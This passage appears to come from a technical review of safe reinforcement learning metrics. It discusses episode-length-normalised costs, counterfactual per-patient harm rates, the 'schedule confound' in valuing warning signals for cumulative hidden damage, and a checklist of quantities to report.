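Eckel and colleagues divide by episode length because total costs look low when episodes end early. On a task with a one-legged robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower costs early in training than a rival method based on soft actor-critic, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76. Dividing by length can also exaggerate the harm in short episodes. One unsafe step in a two-step episode scores 0.50, which is higher than the score for 20 consecutive unsafe years in a 49-year career.

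Whether consecutive violations are worse than spaced ones depends on whether damage heals. If each gentle period repairs one unit, five hard periods in a row break the twenty-period machine, while alternating hard and gentle periods never takes damage above 1. Without repair, the fifth hard period breaks the machine no matter how widely the owner spaces them, so EMCC would rank plans by a difference that doesn't affect total damage.

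### Harm to one patient

A treatment that helps on average may still leave some patients worse off. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm by comparing what happens to a person under one action with what would have happened under a baseline action. If Y(a) is the outcome under action a and a′ is the baseline, the harm rate in state x is

P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

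They also define a harm value, the average size of the loss, in which people who are not harmed count as zero.

In their opening example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms the patient in half of the decisions. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and harms the patient in a quarter of them. Comparing only average outcomes would favour surgery both times and leave out the difference in harm.

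Nobody can observe the outcomes of both surgery and medication for the same patient, so Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ between them, which cannot be estimated from the data. Suppose surgery improves the outcome by 1 on average compared with medication, and the outcomes of each have a standard deviation of 2. If they follow a joint normal distribution, surgery harms 36% of patients at ρ = 0, 13% at ρ = 0.9 and nobody at ρ = 1, although the recorded outcomes would look the same in all three cases.

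Li and colleagues subtract a penalty, β times the harm rate, from the outcome at each step. They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly records over five years. With an assumed correlation of ρ = 0 and β = 5, the estimated harm rate fell from 26.8% to 8.1%, and the average outcome fell by 16%. Other values of ρ gave similar results.

This definition would miss cumulative damage because it compares outcomes within a single step. On the twenty-period machine, hard running yields a higher reward than gentle running in every period, so hard running never counts as harmful. The harm appears only in a comparison of whole episodes.

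A simulator makes such comparisons easy because an experimenter can run the same body twice. Maass does this with his floor layers, so he doesn't have to assume a correlation. His average gain of 4.4 working years combines two groups. The 69% of bodies that would otherwise lose their work before 65 gain an average of 6.3 years. The rest would work until 65 anyway, so they gain no years and lose an average of 0.4 units of output.

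### What a learned schedule already supplies

The value of a warning signal also depends on which agent without the signal is used for comparison. Suppose the second-hand machines start with 0, 1, 2 or 3 units of damage, each equally often. An agent that always runs them hard earns 10.5 on average. An agent that can read the damage and stops at 4 earns 42.5, so reading the damage seems to be worth 32.

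But a fixed schedule of one hard period followed by nineteen gentle ones is safe for all these machines and earns 41. An agent trained on many machines could learn this schedule without any reading. An agent that uses the reading earns only 1.5 more.

Maass calls this difference the schedule confound and expresses it as

gain over a trained agent without the signal = (1 − χ) · gain over an untrained agent without it

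where χ is the fraction of the second gain that the best schedule achieves on its own. For the machines, χ is 30.5/32, or about 0.95, and 5% of 32 gives the 1.5.

His floor layers show a similar gap. The signal added 4.4 years for a body that starts without a learned schedule and 0.65 years for agents trained with PPO on many bodies. The trained agents also produced 0.54 less with the signal than without it. Those without it already worked to age 59.2, compared with 55.2 for bodies that worked at full effort.

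However, the formula does not predict the 0.65. Maass puts χ at 1.40, because a cautious schedule adds more years than the signal does. The formula therefore predicts a loss of 1.77 years, but he measured a gain. The formula holds only if the prediction and the measurement use the same signal-reading agent, and his prediction uses a hand-written decision rule while his measurement uses an agent trained by PPO. A χ above 1 also means the hand-written rule does not make the best use of the signal for lengthening careers, because an agent could always ignore the signal and follow the cautious schedule.

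The figures 0.65 and 4.4 measure different things, so calling this a confound is misleading. The 0.65 compares trained agents, which is the comparison a manufacturer needs if it trains its robots on thousands of simulated bodies and is deciding whether to add a sensor. The 4.4 applies to a body that starts work without knowing which tasks are gentle. If removing a component and retraining the agent changes little, that shows the agent can replace the component, not that the component did nothing.

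### What to report

A report on an agent that causes hidden, cumulative damage should give the quantities below. The right-hand column shows what Maass and Janzen provide for the bricklayer.

| Quantity | Bricklayer experiment |
|---|---|
| Share of episodes that reach the horizon | yes |
| Time and cause of every early ending, as a distribution | in part: averages, spread and the rule responsible |
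| Return of each learned policy and of the reference | not for learned policies |
| Hidden damage at the end and at matched ages | final M for agents that complete; no matched ages |
| Return and damage in the worst tenth of episodes | no |
| Result of each training run, including exceptions | in part: full results for the low-start runs |
| Return of simple plans, such as constant low effort | no |
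| Gains and losses for the same body under a stated baseline | no |
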